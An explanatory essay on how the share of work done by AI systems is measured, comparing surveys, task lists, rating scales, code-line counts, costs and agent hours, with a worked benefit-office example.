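# Measuring what fraction of a task an AI system actually performed

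## What it means to say that AI did part of a task

An AI share is the percentage of a finished piece of work done by an AI system rather than by people. Companies publish AI shares for their own software, researchers estimate them from surveys and usage records, and some employers and governments set targets for them. An automation quota is a rule or target that sets a minimum level of AI use or a minimum AI share. A human-authorship rule limits the AI share or reserves part of the work for people. Both are hard to apply unless two people assessing the same work arrive at roughly the same share, and they can easily disagree.

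A survey of one workplace can produce several different figures for AI's contribution. In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude, asked 132 of its own engineers and researchers how they worked with it (Anthropic, 2025). On average, they reported using Claude in 59% of their work and getting 50% more done as a result. More than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20% of their work to it. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. A journalist could cite this survey to report either that AI does about 60% of the work at Anthropic or that it does less than a fifth.

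The results are compatible because the questions differ. In its *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked staff what percentage of their work "currently involves Claude". An engineer's work involves Claude whether they hand over a whole function or write it by hand and ask Claude about one error message. Anthropic later asked what percentage they "could currently fully delegate", whether or not they had actually delegated it. The same person can truthfully tick 80–100% for involvement and 0–20% for delegation. Anthropic noted that respondents may also have interpreted "fully delegate" differently, with some taking it to mean no checking and others light oversight.

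The 59% also looks a little more precise than it is. Staff chose from five bands, each 20 points wide, so the average depends on the number, presumably the midpoint, used to represent each band. The lowest band covered both people who could delegate nothing and people who could delegate a fifth of their work. The responses were not anonymous, and keen users of Claude were probably more likely to respond, so there is some reason to doubt the reported levels. The main problem, which even a perfect sample would not fix, is that none of the survey's 24 questions asked how much of the finished work Claude had done.

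### The four choices behind a percentage

An AI share is the fraction of a defined body of completed work that is credited to an AI system under a stated unit of work, weight, boundary and credit rule. In a hypothetical example, a caseworker and an AI system together handle an application for a welfare benefit in five steps.

| Step | Human-equivalent time | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the data from the form | 10 minutes | AI system |
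| Check the supporting documents | 15 minutes | Caseworker |
| Calculate the entitlement | 5 minutes | AI system |
| Draft the decision letter | 20 minutes | AI system |
| Review the file and decide | 10 minutes | Caseworker |
| Whole application | 60 minutes | |

Human-equivalent time is the time a competent person would have needed to do the step without AI. The letter therefore counts as 20 minutes even if the AI system produces it in a few seconds. The time the caseworker now spends on the file is a separate quantity. It could be longer than the table suggests if, for example, a machine-drafted letter needs more careful reading than one the caseworker wrote.

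The unit of work is what gets counted, which in the benefit office could be a step, a decision, a sentence in the letter or a whole application. In this example, someone who counts steps will credit the AI system with some of the work, while someone who counts only whole applications that it completed alone will credit it with none.

Weight is how much each unit counts towards the total. Steps could all count equally, or in proportion to their minutes, cost or value. If steps are weighted by minutes, the letter counts four times as much as the calculation. But an error in the calculation could leave the applicant short of money every month, while a clumsy sentence in the letter would probably do no harm.

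The boundary is the rule for which activities belong to the task. The table starts after the form has arrived and stops at the decision. It excludes designing the form, configuring the AI system, the applicant's work gathering documents, and the appeals that a few applicants will make. Google's figure of 75% for the share of its new code generated by AI, which EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), does not count the engineers' approval of that code.

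Anyone defining the boundary of a task must also decide whether to count work that was done only because AI made it easy. Anthropic's staff estimated that 59% of their work involved Claude, and that 27% of this Claude-assisted work would not otherwise have been done, such as dashboards, extra documentation and small repairs. Multiplying the two averages puts such work at about 16% of everything they did, though this is rough because averages of individual answers do not multiply exactly. Excluding it from the total lowers the share of their work that involves Claude from 59% to about 51%, without any change in what they did.

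The credit rule determines how much of a unit is attributed to the AI system when a person also worked on it. The table doesn't show this problem because it lists only one name in each row. If the caseworker rewrites the letter's second paragraph, or recalculates the entitlement by hand before signing, one rule would still credit the whole step to the AI system because it produced the first version. Another would split the credit, and a third would give it all to the caseworker, who is accountable for the result. People often apply such rules informally. One engineer at Anthropic built a complex user interface through repeated exchanges with Claude, and when surprised designers asked who had made it, the engineer replied, "No, Claude did this - I just prompted it." That rule is generous to Claude, and a different one would also have credited the engineer for choosing what to build and judging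 each version.

Anyone who publishes a percentage without these four choices has published a number that nobody else can recompute.

### Use, speed-up and capability

Many of the percentages in circulation are not AI shares under any choice of unit or weight, because they measure something else.

The most common substitute for measuring AI's share of a task is measuring how often people use AI, or how many of them do. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation, collects estimates of the percentage of American businesses that used AI in 2025, which range from 9% to 78%. The highest came from a survey of executives that counted robotics and autonomous vehicles as AI-related technology. Small changes in wording also affect the results. In November 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in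 the production of goods and services" and began asking about use "in any business function", and the result rose from 10% to 17%. Even a perfectly worded question of this type yields only a yes or a no for each firm, so a company where one clerk uses AI counts the same as a company that has rebuilt its whole operation around it.

Usage records avoid some of the problems with surveys, but they also need careful interpretation. Anthropic examined 200,000 internal transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. Between February and August 2025, the average length of the longest run of actions Claude took without human input in each transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2, while the average number of human messages fell from 6.2 to 4.1. These counts don't measure how the work was divided, because one human message may contain the entire design and another may be the decision to discard the result.

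A use rate also combines automation, in which AI takes over a task that a person used to do, with augmentation, in which the person still does the task with AI's help. In the Census Bureau results that Goldschlag summarised, 44% of American firms that use AI reported augmenting workers and 10% reported replacing tasks. Most of the firms that replaced tasks said they had replaced a small number. The same use of AI can count as either automation or augmentation, depending on the unit of work considered. In the benefit office, the AI system automates the drafting of the letter and augments the caseworker's job as a whole.

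Speed-up doesn't measure AI's share of the work either, though people treat it as if it did. An engineer who gets 50% more done finishes three pieces of work in the time two used to take, but the extra piece doesn't make AI's share a third. Claude may have written all three while the engineer checked them, or written none and only answered questions that used to take the engineer an afternoon of searching. The speed-up is the same in both cases. Estimates of speed-up based on people's impressions can also be unreliable. Anthropic pointed to research by METR, an AI research nonprofit, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up.

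A large AI share of the work also doesn't guarantee much of a speed-up. Some of Anthropic's staff spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, mostly because they had to debug and clean up code that they had not written. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) reports a similar problem across 718 firms. It uses 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, and estimates the effect of AI coding tools from differences in when firms adopted them. Coding productivity went up, but the gains did not fully carry through to the amount of software that firms produced. For AI agents, which carry out longer stretches of work on their own, the bottleneck was code review. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of code updates needed revision. The AI-written share of a firm's code could therefore rise steeply while the firm delivers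 only a little more software.

The last candidate is capability, meaning what an AI system could do if somebody asked it to. The best-known attempt to measure this on paid work is probably *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which assembled 240 projects, most of them from freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and input files and produces a deliverable. Human evaluators then judge whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass.

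That rate has risen quickly from 2.5%, the best agent's result when the index came out in October 2025. By the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the newer model of that name, about twice the 20.8% it listed for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

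The 41.3% is the proportion of projects that Fable 5.2 passed, not the proportion of each project that it did. Every project either passes or fails, so a near miss counts as a failure. One project was to make a new 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a differently cut stone. The Center for AI Safety judged Fable 5's version much better than anything from earlier models but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone were carelessly shaped. A jeweller might have reworked the prongs and kept nearly everything else, but that would not have raised the automation rate.

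A pass covers less than a freelancer's whole job, because somebody had already written the brief and gathered the files, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required interaction with other people. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) emphasized that the agent works from one fixed prompt containing everything it needs, whereas people at work go back and forth to find out what is wanted. They concluded that even very high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions, though they granted that this set-up is more realistic for freelance projects than for office work.

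Capability also depends heavily on the choice of tasks and the standard applied. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work and none met the standard it expects of an employee. One of the six, Fable 5.2, passed two projects in five on the Remote Labor Index.

An AI system's capability can be much higher or lower than the share of work it actually does. If an office owns software that calculates entitlements flawlessly but its staff still do the sums by hand, the AI share of that step is zero. A system that cannot take any benefit application all the way from form to decision would score zero on a test of whole applications, but it could still extract the data, calculate the entitlement and draft the letter in every file the office handles.

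## Dividing work into units that can be counted

One analyst might divide a benefit application into five steps and another into three or thirty, and they would get different AI shares from the same work. Analysts mostly take a published list of the tasks in an occupation, break a goal down into smaller goals, or reconstruct the steps from records of what people and machines did.

The standard published list is O\*NET, a US government database that describes about 1,000 occupations and the tasks and skills each involves. Economists use it to estimate how many jobs AI might affect. Its great advantage is that the people measuring AI didn't write it, so they can't have shaped it to suit their result. But it describes each occupation in general, and two caseworkers with the same job title may spend their time on quite different tasks.

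Hierarchical task analysis starts from a goal instead of a job title. The psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan developed it in the 1960s to help design training. The analyst writes down the overall goal, divides it into sub-goals, and adds a plan for the order and conditions in which people do them. In the benefit office, the goal would be a correct decision, and the plan might be to extract the data, check the documents, write to the applicant if a document is missing, and then calculate. The analyst keeps dividing until the probability of failing at a sub-goal, multiplied by the harm that failure would cause, is low enough to accept. By that rule, the five-minute calculation probably needs dividing further, because a mistake there costs the applicant money every month, while the 20-minute letter can stay whole.

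Activity records, such as screen recordings, edit histories, messages and logs of AI sessions, capture work that no job description mentions. They also show that people and AI systems may follow different steps to do the same task. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) reconstructed workflows from the computer activity of people and AI agents doing the same tasks. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design work that people did by hand on the screen. If a designer moves forty objects with a mouse and an agent moves them with one script, a count of recorded actions makes the designer's work look forty times as large.

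### How the Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, classifies recorded activity by O\*NET task. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) sampled a million conversations from the Claude app and a million records from the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, all from one week in November 2025. Claude matched the anonymised transcripts to O\*NET tasks. The app conversations covered more than 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Modifying software to correct errors accounted for 6%.

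A single O\*NET task can cover very different amounts of work. Appel and colleagues point out that "debugging" could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase. Either job adds one conversation to the count.

The unit also differs between the two samples. A conversation in the app can include many exchanges, and about 9% of conversations involve more than one task. An API record is a single request and its reply, because nothing in the data links it to earlier exchanges. The benefit letter would therefore count as one conversation if a caseworker drafted it in the app, but as four records if the office's software drafted it through four API requests.

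Claude also sorts each conversation by how the person worked with it. In the two patterns that count as automation, the user hands over a task and either lets Claude complete it with little back-and-forth ("directive") or comments on the results ("feedback loop"). In the three that count as augmentation, the user asks for an explanation, works through a task jointly with Claude, or asks for feedback on their own work. In November 2025, 52% of conversations in the app were augmentation and 45% were automation, with about 3% fitting neither. Three months earlier, automation had been slightly ahead, at 49% to 47%. Some of that change may be due to Anthropic's switch to a newer Claude model for the classifying. Appel and colleagues say that such switches tend to have modest effects, but the change was itself fairly modest, at four or five points. About three-quarters of the API records were automation.

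The 45% is a share of conversations with Claude, so it can't tell us what share of anyone's work AI did. A caseworker who asks Claude to translate one letter a week and does everything else alone would have an automation rate of 100%.

Researchers can move from conversation records to jobs by counting how many of an occupation's O\*NET tasks appear in the records. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) reports that Anthropic's January study found 49% of jobs could use AI in at least a quarter of their tasks, up from 36% in early 2025. Whether a job reaches a quarter depends partly on how finely O\*NET divides it. A job with eight listed tasks needs two to reach that threshold, but if O\*NET split the other six into twelve, the same two would make up only a seventh of the list.

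This kind of coverage gives the same weight to a task that Claude usually fails at as to one that it usually completes. Appel and colleagues also calculate an adjusted version, which weights each covered task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance within the job. Claude succeeded in 67% of the conversations in the app. If half of a job's tasks were covered, all tasks were equally important and Claude succeeded at that average rate, the adjusted coverage would be about a third. The adjustment seems clearly right in principle, but the success rates are Claude's own assessments of transcripts, which usually end before anyone has found out whether the work was successful.

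A later edition, covering spring 2026, adds a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, whose answers Anthropic linked to samples of their sessions. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than one would estimate for their occupation from the records. One explanation Anthropic offers is that not everybody does every task on their occupation's list. If O\*NET lists twenty tasks and a worker does only the six that suit AI best, AI could do most of that worker's job but only about a third of the occupation's tasks.

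Matching tasks to occupations can also mislead about who is using AI. Managers made up 23% of the survey's respondents, but only 4% of sessions matched management tasks. Many managers presumably used Claude for other tasks, such as writing or coding, which the index counts under writers or programmers.

### Epoch AI's task list for AI research

O\*NET is least useful for new and specialised work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a separate list for the research done at leading AI companies, so that forecasters can track how much of it AI has taken over. The closest O\*NET occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". One of its 15 tasks is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Nearly everything an AI engineer does would fit that description, and O\*NET does not divide the task any further.

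The replacement, which Epoch AI drew up from earlier literature and brainstorming, has more than sixty tasks in six categories. Each category covers a part of the research cycle and has its own inputs and outputs. For the fourth, "Run", the input is something like a finished benchmark with its supporting software, and the output is a set of results. Its tasks fall into three subcategories: monitoring training and evaluation runs, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping the systems that serve models to users reliable. OpenAI has since used the same six categories to sort the tokens (chunks of text) its agents use.

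A list of tasks needs a rule for when to stop dividing them. The Epoch AI researchers split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They also made finer divisions in work that depends on research "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. They considered organising the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would then have appeared several times.

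The splitting rule suits the list's purpose because a half-automated task is hard to rate, and dividing it gives two tasks that are easy to rate. But the rule also makes the number of units depend on forecasts about AI. Work that AI is expected to take over piece by piece becomes many entries, while a large block of work that is equally hard for AI throughout can remain a single entry. A simple count of tasks therefore gives extra weight to areas where automation is currently uneven.

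The Epoch AI researchers then rated how far they thought current AI systems automated each task, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0, not used | AI contributes nothing |
| 1, marginal | AI is sometimes handy for looking things up or polishing text, but people work as they did before |
| 2, assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of the steering and reviews everything |
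| 3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, and a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4, leads | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

The researchers call their ratings "quite subjective". The scale also combines how much of the work AI does with how closely a person directs it, which don't always change together. If an AI system writes every line of a program while an engineer dictates each function, the amount of work suggests a rating of 4, but the close direction suggests a 3.

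### Anthropic's ratings and the problem with averages

The most prominent use of the scale so far is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which proposes several measures that AI developers could report publicly, including how much of AI research and development AI performs. According to a Chinese technology news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude "led" about 26% of this work at Anthropic in August 2026, and more than 90% was at "collaborates" or higher, though none was autonomous. In February, Claude had led less than 1%.

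Anthropic built its own task list rather than simply reusing Epoch AI's sixty-odd tasks. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for a Korean developer forum, notes that outside verification would need a common method and a check of the judging model by a third party or another company's model.

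When a task list has several levels, the measured fraction can depend on which level is counted. In the benefit office, the AI system would probably rate a 4 or 5 on extraction, calculation and the letter, and a 0 on the other two steps, so it would lead 60% of the steps. If the whole application were rated as a single task, it would probably be a 3, because the caseworker makes the decision and puts the pieces together. The AI system would then lead 0% of tasks.

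The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold, because a task is counted only once its rating goes from 3 to 4. If many tasks were just short of a 4 in February, a moderate improvement could have raised many of them to 4 by August. Most of Anthropic's work was still at level 3 in August, so another large jump could happen the same way.

Combining such ratings into one percentage requires an assumption about how much of a task AI does at each level. Suppose that 26% of the work was at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% at level 2. The average is 3.16 out of 5, or 63%. Concluding that AI does 63% of AI research assumes that it does 80% of a level 4 task, 60% of a level 3 task and 40% of a level 2 task, and nothing in the definitions supports those numbers. If the true figures were 90%, 40% and 10%, the same ratings would give 50%.

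The scale is ordinal, so its numbers give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Averaging the ratings can therefore put two workplaces in the wrong order. For example, a tax office with two equally large tasks, both rated 3, has the same average as a housing office with one task rated 1 and an equally large one rated 5. If AI does 5% of the work at level 1, 60% at level 3 and 100% at level 5, it does 60% of the work in the tax office and 52.5% in the housing office. If level 3 instead means 40%, the tax office's share falls to 40%, below the housing office's, although no rating has changed.

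Counting the tasks that reach a given level avoids this problem, because the share of work at "leads" or above doesn't depend on the percentage assigned to each level. Anthropic reported its results this way.

The Economic Index measures autonomy less carefully. Claude rates how much decision-making users leave to it on a scale from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), and Anthropic reports that the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in its chat and Cowork products. The direction is believable, since the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. But the 0.37-point difference isn't an amount of autonomy, so it can't be used to calculate what fraction of the choices Claude made.

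### What happens when a step is split

Suppose the office manager replaces "draft the decision letter" with four steps: fill in the applicant's details, state the decision, explain the reasons and describe how to appeal. The AI system still writes the same letter and the caseworker still does the same checks, but the AI system's share rises from 60% to 75% because it has now done 6 of 8 steps.

The caseworker could do the same with the supporting documents, by listing proof of identity, payslips, the tenancy agreement and bank statements separately.

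| How the office lists the work | Steps done by AI | All steps | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five steps | 3 | 5 | 60% |
| Letter split into four | 6 | 8 | 75% |
| Document check split into four | 3 | 8 | 38% |
| The three AI steps combined into "prepare the file" | 1 | 3 | 33% |

If an AI system did *a* of *n* steps, splitting one of its steps into *k* parts changes its share from *a*/*n* to (*a* + *k* − 1)/(*n* + *k* − 1), which approaches 100% as *k* grows. Splitting one of the caseworker's steps instead changes the share to *a*/(*n* + *k* − 1), which approaches zero. The manager can reach 90% by dividing the letter into 16 parts, perhaps one for each sentence. An office with a target to meet might do this deliberately, but an analyst who knows more about letters than about payslips could do it by accident.

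This would matter less if competent observers always agreed on the units of a task. They would agree on some divisions. Few people would treat half of a multiplication as a task, and most would agree that checking a payslip and writing a letter are different activities. But hierarchical task analysis and Epoch AI's test, both reasonable rules made for different purposes, would divide the same work differently. Hierarchical task analysis would divide the entitlement calculation, because mistakes there could have serious consequences. Epoch AI's test would leave the calculation whole, since software could take over all of it at once, but might well divide the letter, because filling in an address is much easier to automate than explaining a refusal to someone who has lost their income.

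If a unit ends whenever the work passes from the AI system to the caseworker or back, the units depend on the division of labour they are supposed to measure, even though handovers look like a more objective boundary. A letter that the AI system writes in full is one unit, but it becomes two or three once the caseworker takes over the paragraph of reasons. The office can then no longer compare the AI system's share with the previous month's.

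Finished outputs are another possible unit. In its spring 2026 edition, Anthropic began labelling each conversation's main output, such as a document, an explanation or a piece of code, and found one in 93% of chat and Cowork conversations. Outputs are easier to recognise than steps, but some work produces little visible output. In the benefit office, the letter is easy to identify, but 15 minutes of checking documents may leave only a tick in a box.

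Splitting a step into smaller ones changes the share only when every unit counts the same. If the office weights steps by human-equivalent time, the four parts of the letter still add up to 20 minutes. The list still matters, because someone has to estimate the minutes for each entry, and a vague entry such as O\*NET's "debugging" could take ten minutes or a month.

### Tasks that appear, disappear or merge

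Even a list that everyone accepts will go out of date, and AI tends to speed this up. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the "fraction of work done by AIs" a relatively useless measure because having AI changes what work a company does. This objection is hard to answer for trends, but it goes too far for a single month, when the work is whatever people and machines did that month.

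New work can change an AI system's share of a task even when the system takes over nothing from the caseworker. If the benefit office's AI system starts writing a one-page summary of every file, which nobody had time to do before, its share rises from 3 of 5 steps (60%) to 4 of 6 (67%). If instead the caseworker has to start checking the extracted data for errors, the AI system's share falls to 3 of 6 steps (50%).

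Removing a task can be even more misleading. If applicants start typing their details into an online form, nobody has to extract data from paper. The AI system's share then drops to 50%, or 2 of 4 steps, even though the office has become more automated. Epoch AI gives a similar example from research, noting that AI systems may not need to write memos summarising their key findings, as human researchers do, if they can share results with each other in some other way. On a fixed list, "write the memo" would stay at zero, as if AI still couldn't do it. Epoch AI accepts that if AI makes progress by routes that don't resemble human research, a list based on human workflows could miss that progress completely.

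Tasks merge when an AI system does several of them in one pass. A newer system in the benefit office might turn a scanned form directly into a draft letter, leaving no separate extraction or calculation to inspect. The records would then show one AI step where there used to be three, and a list rebuilt from them would give the 33% in the table.

Anthropic's comparison of February with August has the same problem. A list of tasks drawn from July's records would leave out anything staff did in February but had since dropped, and it would include tasks that hardly existed in February.

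An organisation can reduce this problem by fixing its list before it measures anything, so that nobody can redraw the units after seeing the result. It can also publish the result at two levels of detail to show how much it depends on the units. If the benefit office reports 60% on its five-step list and 75% on its eight-step list, readers know that at least 15 points depend on how it divided the letter. If a longer list that also divided the caseworker's steps still gave about 60%, they could trust the figure more. Anthropic's categories already have the levels needed to report results this way.

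The broader level needs a stated credit rule. If the AI system writes three parts of the letter and the caseworker writes the fourth, the finer list can credit each part to whoever wrote it, but neither of them completed "draft the letter" alone. Any gap between the results at the two levels could then come from the credit rule instead of the units.

A fixed list also needs a line for work that isn't on it. If that line grows from 2% to 20% of the office's hours, the list no longer describes the job and the office should replace it. Statisticians have the same problem with price indices because the goods people buy keep changing, so they calculate the old and new versions for an overlapping period. The office could count one month's applications under both lists. If the AI's share for that month is 60% under the old list and 70% under the new one, ten points of any rise from earlier old-list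 figures to later new-list figures come from the change of list.

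## Counting by number, time, cost, output or value

Whatever the work, an AI share comes from one formula:

AI share = sum of (weight × AI's part of the unit) ÷ sum of the weights

AI's part of a unit is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the credit rule. In the benefit application, it is 1 for the extraction, the calculation and the letter, and 0 for the document check and the decision. If every step has a weight of 1, the AI system's share is 3 out of 5, or 60%. If steps are weighted by human-equivalent time, its share is 35 minutes out of 60, or 58%. If the caseworker rewrote a quarter of the letter, and the office split credit according to the amount of text, AI's part of that step would be 0.75, and its share would fall to 55% by number and 50% by time.

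The office could also count words, or the time that the caseworker and the AI system actually spent on the file. The AI system wrote the whole letter, so its share of the words is 100%. It ran for about one minute, while the caseworker spent 25 minutes on the documents and the decision, so its share of the working time is 1 minute in 26, or about 4%.

| Weight | Calculation | AI share | Question it answers |
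|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 3 of 5 | 60% | How much of the procedure does the software cover? |
| Human-equivalent time | 35 of 60 minutes | 58% | How much work would staff take back if the software failed? |
| Words in the letter | All of them | 100% | Who wrote the text? |
| Working time spent | 1 of 26 minutes | 4% | Who or what was busy with the file? |

All four figures are correct, so an office that reports 4% and an office that reports 100% may be running the same software. The share by steps (60%) and the share by time (58%) are close only by coincidence. If the letter were hard enough to take a person an hour to write, the share by steps would still be 60%, but the share by time would be 75%.

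### Time and cost

Human-equivalent time is probably the best default for planning. If the office handles 1,000 applications a month, a month without the software would give caseworkers about 583 extra hours of work.

Counting by the time a person would have needed works less well when AI does jobs that nobody would have paid a person to do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 to reduce one class of API errors. The engineer overseeing Claude estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Suppose a team of ten spent a year on other work without any AI. If the fixes were added to that work, AI would be credited with 4 of the 14 person-years, or 29%, although the team would probably never have given anyone four years to make them.

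The weights also have to be the minutes a person would have needed for each step, not the minutes people spend on it now. Caseworkers no longer spend any time on extraction, calculation or drafting, so weights taken from their current timesheets would be zero for all three steps, and the AI share would be 0%. Published figures can be unclear about which minutes they use. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) says that Anthropic weighted tasks by "human working time" when it estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development. If that means the hours staff now spend, the 26% is probably too low, because staff presumably spend less time on a task once Claude leads it.

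Changing the weights can also change which jobs look most affected by AI. When Anthropic adjusted its task coverage for Claude's success rate and for the time workers spend on each task, data entry keyers and radiologists looked much more affected than they did under the simple count, while teachers and software developers looked relatively less affected.

Cost can mean what the work would have cost without AI, or what the organisation actually paid. The cost without AI is human-equivalent time multiplied by pay. If a senior officer on twice the caseworker's pay has to make the decision, the 10 minutes for that decision count as 20, and the AI share falls from 58% to 50%. To calculate the share of what the organisation actually paid, suppose the caseworker costs $30 an hour and the AI system's minute costs 10 cents. The caseworker's 25 minutes then cost $12.50, and AI accounts for less than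 1% of the amount paid.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day through coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The Rundown AI gives $2,400 a day for October, which fits the finding in Emberson's short analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If a researcher costs $2,000 a day, which is only a guess, AI's share of the combined cost rose from 23% to 55% in about two months. If OpenAI then halved its list prices, the share would drop to 38% with no change in the work.

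### Lines of code

Software companies usually measure output. In April 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The figure was 25% in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*.

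Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Yet Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code.

Anthropic explains the gap between 80% and 90% in a footnote. The leaders' 90% estimate includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged to production, the software the company runs. This alone could account for the difference. If Claude writes 80 of every 100 production lines, and all of another 100 lines of scripts and experiments, it writes 180 of the 200 lines, or 90%.

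The 80% figure is also conservative about production code. Anthropic's system for tracing lines back to Claude misses some of its work, and some of the remaining lines were generated by ordinary software tools rather than written by people. Suppose that of 100 merged lines, Claude wrote 81, a tool generated 10 and engineers typed 9. Claude's share is 81% of all the lines, but 90% of those written by either Claude or a person.

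Anthropic also found that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which suggests that these omissions matter. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines and now merges 800, and Claude writes 80% of them, the other 160 lines are more than the engineer's whole output in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review Claude seem unlikely to be typing more than before. If they still wrote 100 lines themselves, Claude's share would be about 88%. This check is rough, since the typical engineer's output and the company's total may grow at different rates, but it makes the leaders' 90% look more plausible.

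Google's 75% and Anthropic's 80% may measure different things, so they don't show that Anthropic is slightly more automated. "New code" at Google may or may not include experiments, and the two companies may give credit differently when an engineer accepts a suggestion and then edits it.

In a survey by the software company Sonar, 979 technology professionals estimated how much of the code they committed or contributed in 2025 was "generated or significantly assisted" by AI. The average was 42%, EconoTimes reports. This measure gives AI more credit than one that counts only generated code, because a function that a person wrote with a lot of help from AI counts in full. The sample was also skewed towards AI users, since everyone in it had used AI at work in the past year. The average is still far below Google's figure, probably in part because the survey covers all of 2025 and many employers.

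The average also gives every developer the same weight, however much code they write. Suppose one developer writes 1,000 lines, 10% of them with AI, and another writes 9,000 lines, 90% of them with AI. Their average share is 50%, but AI helped with 8,200 of the 10,000 lines, or 82%. If heavy users of AI produce more code, as Anthropic's experience suggests, a survey average will be lower than the share of lines written with AI, even if everybody answers accurately.

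All these figures reward length. An engineer who replaces 500 confusing lines with 50 clear ones improves the software but adds only 50 lines to the count. West (2026), in *The Code-Generation Percentage Your Org Shouldn't Be Measuring*, compares the measure to judging progress on an aircraft by its weight. West, a software developer whose own code comes mostly from AI agents, argues that the percentage is popular because a computer can calculate it automatically, while it has become harder to measure whether AI helps. If so, the percentage's frequent use is weak evidence that it is useful.

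### Agent hours and tokens

OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so 3.1 agent-workdays is 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Researchers often run several agents at once, and those agents can start others, whose hours also count. By October the average had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August, agents that Anthropic staff use interactively ran for six hours for every hour that employees worked.

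If work were weighted by running time, OpenAI's agents would have done 76% of it in August, or 3.1 of every 4.1 workdays. The same calculation gives the benefit office's software 4%, mainly because it is quick. Its share would rise to 29% if it took ten minutes instead of one to produce the same data, sum and letter, and would fall to 0.4% if an upgrade cut its running time to six seconds.

This happens because running time, like electricity, is an input the organisation uses to get work done. The total includes unsuccessful attempts, so an agent that spends all night on a bug and never fixes it still adds a full agent-workday. Such failures are common enough to matter. The Rundown AI reports that in October OpenAI's agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

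Tokens have the same flaw, since a better model may need far fewer of them to solve the same problem. OpenAI's publications differ on how to describe them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues write in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that "output has grown rapidly", and cite as evidence that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For the median researcher, the increase was more than fiftyfold. Output tokens are text that a model produces, as opposed to text it reads, so the increase doesn't imply that the lawyers finished 13 times as many contracts. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) lists agent usage under "Inputs" and lines of code under "Outputs", which seems right.

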